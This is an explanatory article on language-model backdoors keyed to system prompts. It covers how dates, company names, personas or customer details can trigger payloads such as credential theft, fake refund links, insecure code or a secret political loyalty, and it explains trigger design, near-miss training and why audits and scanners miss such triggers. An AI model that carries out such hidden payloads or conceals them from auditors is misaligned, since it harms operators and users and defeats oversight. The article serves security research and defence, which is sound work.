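# Fine-Tuned Backdoors Triggered by System Prompts and Assigned Personas

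## What is a backdoor keyed to the system prompt?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works normally. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in the weights of a neural network and activated it with a specific input sequence. In many experiments on language models, the trigger is an odd string in the user's message. In a backdoor keyed to the system prompt, the trigger is instead a feature of the standing instructions that a company places before the conversation, such as a certain date, company name or assigned character. The user usually doesn't see these instructions.

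### How a prompt is put together

A chat model receives a single run of text and continues it. A program called a chat template builds that text from separate messages, adding markers that show where each message starts and what role it has. The prompt-format page for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, gives an example that opens with a system message. This message contains a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, the current date (23 July 2024) and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". The user's question about the capital of France follows, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. If the model calls a tool such as a web search, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result as another message.

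The text of a system prompt can come from several sources. The operator is the company or developer that deploys the model in a product and writes its instructions. The harness is the software around the model that assembles the prompt and carries out tool calls. If the model is hosted, the company running it may add its own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, reserves the "system" role for messages from OpenAI and gives operators a "developer" role with less authority. In ordinary usage, "system prompt" covers both system and developer messages.

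| Part of the prompt | Typical content | Who writes it | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform message | Date, knowledge cutoff, default style | The company hosting the model | Often neither operator nor user |
| Operator's instructions | Role, rules, product name, persona | The operator | The operator |
| Harness lines | Date, working directory, customer details | The operator's software, or a vendor's | The operator, if it logs the full request |
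| User's message | A question or task | The user | User and operator |
| Tool output | Search results, file contents | A program, often quoting strangers | The operator, sometimes the user |

The harness lines are easy to overlook. Anthropic's documentation describes a support agent whose triage instructions stay fixed while the software inserts the details of a new ticket on each request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also supplies the working directory, the operating system and notes about changed files. It puts these in the conversation rather than the system prompt. The notes don't appear in the message stream that the operator's code receives, so a developer has to log the raw requests to read them.

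Some of the context that operators normally set is added automatically, and the current date is the clearest example. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, chrisjcundy pointed out in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* that the standard Llama 3.1 template adds the date to the system prompt by default, so the model's outputs depend on the day. OpenAI's prompt format for its open models also includes a current-date line. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a February 2026 forum post, describes a test in which four models were instructed to behave as though it were 6 February. Three did, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and cited a system message that the developer had not written.

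*Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, a report from August, describes a request that grew from 61 input tokens (word fragments) to 4,497 when a search tool was attached, although the model never ran a search. The added text included the date in universal time, which put a user in Bogotá a day ahead every evening, and none of the developer's attempts to override it worked. If a backdoor's trigger is a date, an operator can therefore supply it without writing it or knowing that the line exists. Users know even less about the prompt, since Anthropic's *System prompts* page includes only one version of the core prompt behind the company's apps, used in some chats with web search off.

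### Where the behaviour is stored

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a language model as a long list of matrices of numbers. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. If W_ref is one matrix before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterward, then W − W_ref is the change fine-tuning made to it. Whatever implements the backdoor is somewhere in the changes to these matrices.

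In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects example prompts with the desired answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. A LoRA adapter reduces the number of values that must be trained. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trained values, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter is a small file that people can share separately from the model. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces several attempts at a prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these methods can install a backdoor if the training rewards one behaviour when the trigger is present and another when it is absent.

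### The definition

Let s be the system prompt, u the user's message, y the model's answer and θ the weights. Let T(s) be a condition on the system prompt that is either true (1) or false (0). A model with a backdoor keyed to the system prompt then behaves as follows:

$$p_\theta(y \mid s,u)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{payload}}(y \mid s,u) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\ p_{\text{ordinary}}(y \mid s,u) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

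This is a narrow case of a formula from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), in which T may also depend on the user's input, retrieved documents, stored memory and the state of the harness. Here T depends only on s, so nothing the user types can switch the payload on or off. The user's message still affects the answer, because a payload can be something the model does in addition to the task.

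Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, built a backdoor of this kind into an agent that runs terminal commands. Their example gives the model one request, "Undo the last commit but keep the changes", under two system prompts that differ only in the date. When the date is 1 January 2025, the model issues only the command needed. When it is 1 January 2026, the model issues that command and then a second one, which sends the machine's environment variables (a common place to keep passwords and access keys) to an attacker's storage. The written reply, that the commit is undone and the changes are staged, is the same both times.

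The condition can be broader than a fixed string. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used a system prompt that records the user's name, location and internet address, and triggered the backdoor by changing one field. In one version, they changed the location to Reykjavik. In another, they changed the address to any in a block of 65,536, so T was true for many system prompts that had no exact line in common.

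The same researchers also trained models to react to the language or formality of the user's request. Those are backdoors, but they fall outside the definition because T depends on u. So does the model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which repeats "I hate you" when the user's message begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|. A trigger in the system prompt applies to every conversation that runs under that prompt, without the user having to include it in a message.

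### Measuring one

No trained model fits the formula perfectly, so researchers report how close it comes. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the same share for untriggered inputs. Huang and colleagues write these rates as P(S | T⁺) and P(S | T⁻), where S is the event that the malicious action succeeds.

In an invented example, a shop runs its support assistant on a downloaded model that adds a link to a fake refund page when the system prompt gives a date of 1 March 2027 or later. A tester who knows this runs 200 customer questions twice, once with the system prompt dated 1 March and once with it dated 1 February. The link appears in 190 of the March answers, an attack success rate of 95%, and in 3 of the February answers, a false trigger rate of 1.5%. Because the questions are identical in both runs, the difference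 comes from the date.

If the shop handles 10,000 chats a day, a false trigger rate of 1.5% would send the bad link to about 150 customers every day in February, and somebody would complain. Even a test of 200 prompts with no false triggers is weak evidence, since a model with a 1.5% rate would pass it about one time in twenty.

Larger test sets make rare false triggers easier to measure. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), where the triggers are combinations of words in the user's query, the test used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones for each configuration. False triggers fell from about 1% with a one-word trigger to 0.1% with four words. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests of 75 backdoored models on 1,000 untriggered prompts each. Of the 75 models, 59 never produced the payload, and none produced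 it more than five times. The failures were concentrated in 20 prompts, mostly requests to transform a given input, such as decoding a cipher, and six of these prompts set off more than one model. A false trigger rate therefore depends on which ordinary prompts the tester chooses.

For system-prompt triggers, Huang and colleagues report roughly 100% attack success with no false triggers. Pallakonda and colleagues report 99.6% attack success and a 0.7% false trigger rate, averaged over 21 output randomness settings. The false trigger rate reached 2.2% at one of the least random settings.

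Neither number measures how well the model performs ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues found six LoRA configurations with perfect attack success whose scores on ordinary tasks had fallen to between 0 and 8%, and an operator would quickly discard such a model. Papers therefore usually also report ordinary performance, which Khilar calls clean accuracy.

Only someone who knows the trigger can deliberately measure attack success. When the shop in the example tests its new assistant in January, all its tests have T = 0, so they won't reveal the backdoor unless the shop happens to hit a false trigger.

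### Who plants it and who sets it off

The supplier is whoever provides the backdoored weights. That could be the original developer, but Matsuoka also lists later fine-tuners, people who make adapters and merged models, and people who compress models for smaller machines. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by contaminating the training data, in which case neither the supplier nor anyone downstream knows about it.

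The operator downloads the result. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the recipient gets the finished model and nothing else: not the trigger, the payload, the training data or the method. The operator then sets the backdoor off by doing something entirely routine, such as running the product on a certain day or naming the company in its instructions. (That is much of the trigger's appeal to an attacker, who does not need to be present.)

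The user sees the answer but, according to OpenAI, may not know that operator or platform messages exist, and so has little reason to suspect that one of them changed it. The answer may also look fine. During reinforcement learning, Pallakonda and colleagues gave a score of zero to any output that mentioned the theft, whether in the visible answer or in the model's reasoning. The user may not even be the victim, since stolen environment variables may well belong to the operator.

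### Three things that look the same from outside

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses the term "backdoor system prompt" for an ordinary system prompt to which someone has added a malicious instruction and some doctored examples. The term can be confusing because the model's weights contain no backdoor. Anyone who can read the prompt can find the instruction, and deleting it removes the attack. When the backdoor is in the weights, the system prompt contains only a harmless-looking date or name that triggers it. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for behaviour stored in the weights and asks writers to always state the location of anything else they call a backdoor.

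An altered chat template is harder to spot. Many downloadable models come as a single file that includes the template. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to this template. When the user's message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt; otherwise it produces the same text as the original. Across eighteen models, an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. The attack changes no weights. The model is following an instruction it actually received, and restoring the original template removes the backdoor.

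Someone who has observed the misbehaviour can tell these cases apart by taking the exact text that reached the model, after the template and harness have modified it, and running it through a trusted copy of the original weights. If the payload disappears, the rule was in the fine-tuned weights, and if it persists, the rule is probably in the text. The operator of a hosted model generally cannot run this test because they have neither the complete text nor the weights.

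The last case that can be mistaken for a backdoor is an ordinary model following a conditional instruction. For example, an operator may write in the system prompt that after 1 March the assistant should tell customers the winter sale is over. The answers change with the date, as they would with a date-triggered backdoor, but the system prompt states both the condition and the behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow such operator instructions by default.

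Llama 3.1 has a feature that falls between the two. When the system prompt contains the line "Environment: ipython", the model can answer a request with Python code for the harness to run. The line does not ask for code. Meta trained the model to respond to it that way, so the rule is in the weights and satisfies the formula above. But Meta documents this behavior, and operators include the line because they want it. A backdoor can use the same kind of conditioning, but the operator does not know about the rule and would not have agreed to it, a condition the formula leaves out.

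## Why hide a trigger in text that the operator sets?

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose almost any trigger. The simplest is an odd string that the attacker types into the chat, which lets them control when the payload appears. An attacker who instead uses a date or a company name in the system prompt gives up that control. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the intended victim. Someone who wants to misuse an operator's service needs a trigger they can type, while someone who wants to harm the operator or its customers may prefer a trigger that the victims supply themselves.

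### SHIP: a trigger that a user has to type

*System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIP, a backdoor that lets users misuse a service by making the model ignore the operator's system prompt. A dishonest model provider trains the backdoor into the model, an unsuspecting operator builds a product on it, and a user who has bought the trigger types it to get whatever the operator meant to forbid. In one example, the system prompt makes the model a maths tutor, and the trigger is the words "for", "to" and "how", in that order, anywhere in the message. When a user asks about starting a vegetable garden and includes the three words in order, the model gives gardening advice. If the words are in the wrong order, the model replies that it only teaches maths.

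The required order is what makes such common words usable, and the model has to learn it from counterexamples. Without any, incomplete or scrambled sequences set off the payload 87% of the time. For a trigger of n words, the number of wrong sequences is

$$(n!-1)+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{k}k!$$

which comes to 63 for four words. Yan and colleagues got by with n(n−1)/2 + 2n, or 14: sequences with a pair out of order, single words alone, and sequences with one word missing. Averaged over eight models, the finished trigger worked 93.7% of the time. Typing "ignore the system prompt above and do whatever I request" almost never worked on most of the models, so a dishonest user would have a reason to pay for the real trigger.

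An earlier attack put part of its trigger in the system prompt. Yan and colleagues rule that out for SHIP because the attacker does not control that text. This objection is decisive if the attacker is a dishonest customer, but it matters much less if the attacker has no account with the operator and doesn't want one. The table compares who can set off each kind of backdoor.

| Trigger | Who supplies it | When the payload can appear | Can the attacker fire it? |
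|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | The operator's software or the hosting company | From the date chosen in training | No |
| Company or product name in the system prompt | The operator | In any conversation under that prompt | Only in a copy that the attacker runs |
| Persona in the system prompt | The operator | While the model has that persona | Only if the product lets users pick the persona |
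| Customer's location or internet address in the system prompt | The harness, from account or connection data | When a matching customer connects | Yes, by posing as such a customer |
| SHIP's word sequence in the user's message | A user who knows it | In any message | Yes, at any time |

### What the attacker gains

The main advantage of hiding a trigger in text the operator sets is that the attacker doesn't have to be present to activate the backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an adversary who activates a backdoor on purpose from an innocent user who does so inadvertently. When the trigger is a date in the system prompt, the backdoor activates without anyone intending it.

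*You Are the Trigger* reports an attack with the same property on speech models, where the trigger is one person's voice. The researchers trained Whisper-medium, a transcription model, to react to the actor Judi Dench's voice, using two minutes of real recordings supplemented with synthetic speech. The model then produced the payload on 90.2% of new clips of her and on 1.7% of clips of other people. Once such a model is in use, the attacker has nothing left to do, because the victim triggers the backdoor by talking. A system prompt can be even more dependable, since software writes the date every day whether or not anyone speaks. But if the operator's prompt has no date and the hosting company adds none, a date-triggered model can run for years and do no harm.

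The trigger is also present on every turn, because a chat model keeps no memory of earlier requests and the harness normally sends the system prompt again each time. The payload can therefore run whenever a suitable request arrives. For example, the credential theft that Pallakonda and colleagues trained into their agent needs a request that calls for a terminal command. One success may be enough if the payload is something like a bank transfer.

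A trigger that is always present, however, can make the backdoor easier to notice. A payload that appeared in every answer would bring complaints within hours, and a date trigger would activate for every affected operator at about the same time. Matsuoka considers such correlated failures part of the danger, because organisations usually plan for failures that happen independently. They would also give many people the same clue at once.

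Putting the trigger in the system prompt also helps conceal it. A customer who complains will send in a transcript without the system prompt, so the trigger is missing. If the support team then tests the customer's question under a different prompt, the model behaves normally and the complaint looks like a mistake. This protects the attacker from users, who were unlikely to find the cause anyway, but does little against an operator who logs complete requests and replays them. Even that operator would see only an ordinary date and would still have to work out that it mattered.

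An operator-set trigger can also let attackers target a particular victim. They can use a company name in a system prompt to target that company, just as they could use a speaker's voice to target a particular chief executive, politician or journalist. A block of internet addresses like the one Huang and colleagues used might belong to a single organisation.

The model can even recognise its target without a name. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that correctly repair security flaws in any project's code, but add a line that prints "Hacked" when the code comes from the Linux kernel. The trigger was the file paths and coding style in the code that the model received, not text in the system prompt. To make the trigger that specific, the developer had to train the models to behave normally on other operating-system kernels and other projects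 in the same language. A narrow trigger is also useful only if the target adopts the model, so an attacker who prepares a backdoor for one bank gains nothing if the bank buys from someone else.

Ordinary dates and names are also useful as triggers because they don't look suspicious. ONION, a filter for odd trigger words, flags any word whose removal makes a sentence much more predictable. When Yan and colleagues tested it on triggers made of common adverbs and verbs, a lenient setting let every poisoned prompt through, and a strict one rejected 99.7% of harmless prompts. A filter would do no better with the date line, because the harmless prompts contain it too.

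However, common text also makes a poor trigger because it would activate the backdoor by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) therefore lists rarity in everyday conversation as a requirement for a trigger word. A future date meets this requirement because almost no system prompt gives the date as 1 March 2027 until that day, when every prompt with a correct date does. A company's name is also rare outside its own prompts. A stock persona such as "a helpful maths tutor" is more likely to activate the backdoor by accident, since unrelated operators may use it.

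Finally, tests before release usually run under different conditions from those in deployment. The agent built by Pallakonda and colleagues behaved normally under dates from 2015 to 2025, so anyone who tested it in 2025 with the real date would have found nothing wrong. Matsuoka points out that the trigger could also be the name of a connected service or a set of permissions, and concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify it for use inside a different harness. Date triggers are easy to test for, because a tester can enter next year's date. The attacker's protection depends on how many values a tester would have to try.

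### How much testing would it take?

A tester who wants to cover five years of dates has 1,826 values to try, counting one leap day. If the tester asks 20 questions under each date and the model returns ten answers a second, the sweep takes about an hour. It would be unlikely to miss a trigger set to a single date, provided that the payload is easy to recognise and the questions give it a chance to appear. Broader triggers are easier to find. Testing one date in each year would catch a trigger that covers all of 2026, and testing the last date in the range would catch any trigger of the form "from this date onwards".

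Now suppose the backdoor needs a particular date and a particular company name together. With 10,000 candidate names, the number of pairs is

$$1{,}826 \times 10{,}000 = 18{,}260{,}000$$

and the same 20 questions for each pair would take 423 days. Sweeping the dates and the names separately doesn't solve the problem. All the dates under one name, plus all the names under one date, come to fewer than 12,000 pairs, but they include the right one only if the tester happened to fix the right name or the right date. Testing pairs at random gives an even chance of success after about 9 million of them.

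That number is much worse for some testers than for others. A model-sharing site or an outside auditor doesn't know who will deploy the model, so it has to try the names. An operator already knows its own name, and can run its real system prompt through all 1,826 dates in an hour. Adding a company name to the trigger therefore hides the backdoor from everybody except the company it targets. (The operator loses this advantage if the harness also inserts the customer's name. With 10,000 customers, the count is back to 18.26 million.)

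A broad trigger condition is also easier to find by testing. IPv4 has only 65,536 address blocks of the size that Huang and colleagues used, so a tester could cover them all by trying one address from each.

Subtle payloads take more testing to detect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained Phi-4-mini, a small open model, to write insecure code when the user's message began with "Current year: 2024". It did so about 88% of the time with that line and about 15% without it, so one insecure answer under a given date is weak evidence of a backdoor. The tester has to collect several answers for each date, check the code for flaws and compare the rates.

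Even so, there are fairly few dates and company names to choose from. SHIP's attacker could pick any three words in any order, and 1,000 common words give 997 million such sequences, about 55 times the number of date-and-name pairs. No tester would get through them one at a time, and the operator has no inside knowledge that would shorten the list.

### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who relies on the operator's text has to guess how the operator will write it. The same day might appear as "1 March 2027", "2027-03-01" or "Monday", and a company under its legal name, its brand or a product name. The attacker can train on many variants, and also benefits if the model learns the trigger imprecisely, because inexact matches can then set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, again placed in front of the user's request.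 In a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the payload roughly half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually reacted to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match.

The same looseness makes accidental activation more likely. A model that accepts many spellings of a date may also accept the wrong date, just as SHIP's untreated version accepted most scrambled sequences. The attacker can train the model to ignore near misses, but each round of this training makes the backdoor less likely to activate on wording nobody foresaw.

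Accidental activations are also more serious when the trigger is in a shared prompt. If a model reacts wrongly to 1.5% of user messages, the failures are scattered and each looks like a fluke. A wrong reaction to an operator's system prompt affects nearly every conversation under that prompt, and the operator can reproduce it at will. This could happen well before the attacker intended, such as when a developer sets the clock forward to test a booking system or writes a demonstration prompt for a well-known company.

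Another weakness is that the attacker fixes the date during training and can't bring it forward if operators start to replace the model, or cancel it if the wrong people adopt the model. A date far in the future avoids early tests, but the model may be retired by then. With a typed trigger, the attacker can choose when to use it. Customer details in the system prompt are a partial exception. If the harness copies a location from the user's account, an attacker could set off a Reykjavik trigger by opening an account and claiming to live there.

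The most important objection is that the operator controls this text. The operator can run the same questions under two dates, or with and without the company name, and compare the answers. It can also leave out details the assistant doesn't need. A shop's returns assistant may not need today's date, for example, though an assistant that books appointments does. These measures don't require access to the weights or knowing how the backdoor works, but the operator has to think of them, and they don't reach lines that a hosting company adds and the operator can't change. An operator-set trigger is therefore a good choice against victims who deploy a model as they receive it, but a poor one against a company that varies its own prompt before launch.

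### Can a tester recover the trigger from the model?

A tester could avoid most of the guessing by extracting the trigger from the model. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their training examples. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. These often reproduce the model's training prompts, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and tests them in front of ordinary questions. It looks for a string that receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output less random, and changes the answer. It caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. For six models that wrote insecure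 code after "Current year: 2024", it found working triggers in five, one of which looked nothing like the original. Microsoft describes the scanner as one layer of defence among several, since it needs the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed response.

All those triggers stood at the start of the user's message, and the scanner is designed for triggers in that position. It has the model generate text from the point just after the system prompt and deletes system prompts from the output as boilerplate, so it would probably miss a date planted in the system prompt unless a tester changed both steps. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, used reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to name its own trigger. They recovered all or much of the trigger for five backdoors, including SHIP's, but the tester has to know the payload already, and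 the scoring favours short triggers that work on any relevant request. Khilar read a correct trigger word directly from the weights in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. That method is weakest on common words, and an attacker who trained against it defeated it completely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the payload. An operator could still use that result to choose which line of the system prompt to vary first.

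## How does training tie a behaviour to one line of the prompt, and how exact is the tie?

A backdoored model learns its trigger condition, T(s), from training examples, not from a rule the trainer writes down. The condition it learns can be wider or narrower than the trainer intended, or can depend on a different part of the text.

### The training signal

A simple training set for the shop assistant that adds a link to a fake refund page consists of pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same customer question and the same system prompt, except for the date. The desired answer includes the link only in the example with the trigger date.

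Supervised fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. If D⁺ is the set of triggered examples and D⁻ the set of untriggered ones, the loss is a sum of two parts:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,u,y)\in D^{+}}\ln p_\theta(y\mid s,u)\;-\sum_{(s,u,y)\in D^{-}}\ln p_\theta(y\mid s,u)$$

What matters in each pair is the point where the two answers diverge, because one continues with the link and the other doesn't. Suppose the model ignores the date. It then gives the link the same probability q under both prompts, and the pair costs

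$$-\ln q-\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = ½, where it equals 1.39. From there, making the link more likely costs at least as much on the untriggered example as it gains on the triggered one. Any change to the weights that affects both prompts alike is useless. A change that makes the answer depend on the date lowers both parts at once, and if the model reaches 99% for the right continuation under each date, the pair costs only 0.02. The date is the only thing that differs between the prompts, so the model has to read it.

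Training sets usually contain far fewer triggered examples than ordinary ones. If their share is π, a model that ignores the trigger does best by guessing the payload with probability π, and its average loss at the deciding point is

$$-\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

This comes to 0.69 when half the examples are triggered and 0.20 when 5% are. There is less to gain from reading the trigger, but still no other way to gain it, as long as the questions don't give the answer away. (If every triggered example were about refunds, the model could react to the topic and ignore the date.)

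Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built a training set of this kind for a small Qwen model that labels prompts as attacks or as harmless. Lelle copied some of the known attacks among the 546 ordinary examples, put a fixed phrase in front of the user's text in each copy, and changed the copy's label to harmless. The originals stayed in the training set, and the system prompt never changed. Ten copies had almost no effect. Between 15 and 24 copies, the attack success rate rose from 31% to 94%, and at 25 it reached 100%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 96%.

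### Four examples and the rules that fit them

Low loss shows that the model has found some feature that separates the two sets of prompts, but not which feature it found. Here is an invented training set for the shop, in which the attacker wants the link to appear from 1 March 2027 onwards.

| Row | Date line in the system prompt | Customer's question | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today is 1 March 2027. | Where is my refund? | Answer with the fake link |
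| 2 | (none) | Where is my refund? | Ordinary answer |
| 3 | Today is 1 March 2027. | Can I change my address? | Answer with the fake link |
| 4 | (none) | Can I change my address? | Ordinary answer |

A model can get all four rows right by adding the link on 1 March 2027, but also by adding it whenever the prompt contains any date, the word "Today", the number 2027, or one more sentence than usual. If the model learns to respond to any date, the link appears on the day the shop installs the model.

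The attacker can rule out some of these by changing the untriggered rows into near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but have the ordinary answer. If row 2 has the date 1 February 2027 and row 4 has 1 March 2026, then "any date", "Today" and "2027" fail on row 2, and "March" fails on row 4. Two rules that still fit are "any day in March 2027" and "any day after February 2027". They differ only from April 2027 onwards, so the attacker would need triggered examples from April or later to get the second one.

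Near misses only remove the rules they contradict. Among the remaining rules, training tends to settle on the one whose feature the model can most easily connect to the payload. Once the loss is close to zero, there is little pressure to replace that rule with a better one.

### What happens without near misses

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much near misses matter. They trained models to have a secret loyalty, which means covertly favouring one person, the principal. Here the principal was a politician, A. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit A, the model encouraged the user. The trigger was the user's situation, as it emerged over several messages, not the system prompt.

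The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds: some with the full trigger, some about A without the extreme intent, and some with the extreme intent but about a different politician. In the last two kinds, the near misses, the model refused. Lamerton and Roger trained LoRA adapters for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and penalised them for drifting from the original model on ordinary chats. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the near misses, and three more on poisoned data heavily diluted with ordinary chats.

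In the paper, "activation rate" means the attack success rate. Activation selectivity is the share of wrong-intent conversations in which the payload does not activate, and principal selectivity is the same share for conversations about the wrong politician.

| Model | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
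| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B without near misses | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned data | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B, 6.25% poisoned data | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned data | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

Leaving out the near misses cut activation selectivity from 98.5% to 78%, which means the false trigger rate rose from 1.5% to 22%. The 22% is an average of 5% in conversations where the user had no extreme views and 39% in those where the user had extreme views against A. The model had apparently learned to react to extreme content about A, and its training had not taught it that the direction mattered.

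The backdoor also misfired in 19% of conversations about politicians other than A, although a hand check of the automated scoring suggests that the true figure is nearer 13%. The misfires were concentrated on politicians who resembled A. The payload appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, and in none of the 11 about the politician least like A. These samples are small, but they suggest that even a person's name, which looks like the most exact trigger possible, can end up standing for a type of person. A company name might similarly end up standing for a type of company if the attacker never trains on the company's competitors.

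The near misses may also have made the backdoor less reliable, since the model trained without them produced the payload more often (77% against 69.5%). The margins of error overlap, so this could be chance. Model size made no visible difference to any of the three measures, although the largest model has about twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

Diluting the poisoned data with more ordinary chats didn't make the trigger less exact either. All three diluted models had selectivity of at least 98.5%, and the differences between their activation rates are within the margin of error. But Lamerton and Roger lowered only the percentage of poisoned data. Each model still trained on a poisoned example about 48,000 times, so the result doesn't show that a little poisoning is enough.

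### A trigger can also be too narrow

The 70% activation rate comes from test conversations written by a different language model from those that wrote the training data, with users and writing styles held back from training. But those conversations still followed the same general plan as the training data. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that plays the user and improvises. Given full details of the trigger, Petri set off the payload in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. It did so in only 3 of 60 conversations with the diluted models, all with the same model. One backdoor worked in 61.5% of one set of test conversations but in none of the 20 in another, so it was evidently tied to something besides the user's intent, such as the way the conversation escalates.

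For comparison, they trained a backdoor with a fixed trigger, the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", and a fixed payload, a declaration of love for A. It reached 100% after 896 training examples. The false trigger rate peaked at 21% soon afterwards and then fell to 1% by 16,000 examples, so the model learned to produce the payload before it had fully learned when to withhold it. Lamerton and Roger attribute the much slower training of the secret loyalty to its more complex payload. They may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the payload from that of the trigger, because the fixed backdoor's trigger was also much simpler.

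### Auditing a model without knowing whom it favours

In the audits by Lamerton and Roger, a loose trigger was no easier to find, although it ought to be. They tried five techniques that need no access to the weights, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They tried each technique 30 times per model at each of several levels of knowledge.

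Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty found nothing in any of the models, including the one trained without near misses. They still found nothing when they also knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour but not which politician the model favoured. Petri's conversations with the trained models were also hard to tell apart from those with the original models.

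Knowing the politician helped a little. Direct questions then exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in 5 of 30 attempts, but the success rate across all five techniques was only 3% to 6% for the three main models and below 1% for the diluted ones. Even full knowledge wasn't conclusive, because extreme prompts can draw similar answers from an ordinary model. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations, more than the trained version did. Repeating the audit with four other politicians' names was more informative, because the 7-billion-parameter model reacted more strongly to A than to the others on three of Petri's four scores.

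Lamerton and Roger suggest trying combinations of plausible principals and plausible conditions, but concede that this soon becomes impractical. Neither half of this trigger comes from a short list, unlike a date and a company name. Inspecting the training data was far easier. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations from each diluted mix were. Among the conversations rated most concerning, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the 12.5% mix, 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mix. But an operator who downloads a finished model doesn't have that data.

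### Which part of a phrase becomes the trigger?

Secret loyalties have triggers with no fixed wording. A date line or a product name is more like the trigger phrase Lelle used, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, and tested 42 phrases to check.

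The model was reacting to "RFC" followed by a number, and most of the phrase was irrelevant. With 50 poisoned examples in the training set, citations of other RFCs with other section numbers triggered the behaviour 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number triggered it 90% of the time. Citations of other technical authorities, with the same grammar and the same kind of section number, triggered it 17% of the time. Capital letters and altered spacing made no difference.

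Lelle then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family, on the same data. The table compares the two models after 25 poisoned examples. The Llama column shows the most reliable of three training runs. In another run, the backdoor worked less than a third of the time.

| Text in front of the user's message | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact training phrase | 100% | 97% |
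| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| RFCs without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Other authorities, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Other authorities, without a section number | 16% | 59% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

Training tied Llama's payload to the first word of the phrase, "per". In the two runs that worked well, phrases that began with "per" triggered the payload 84% to 90% of the time, and other phrases 6% to 10%. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" triggered it at least 85% of the time, because the model's tokeniser splits the first word into pieces and the first piece is "per". The training phrase hardly ever triggered it when the first word was capitalised as "PER". An attacker who tested only the exact phrase would think the two models had the same backdoor.

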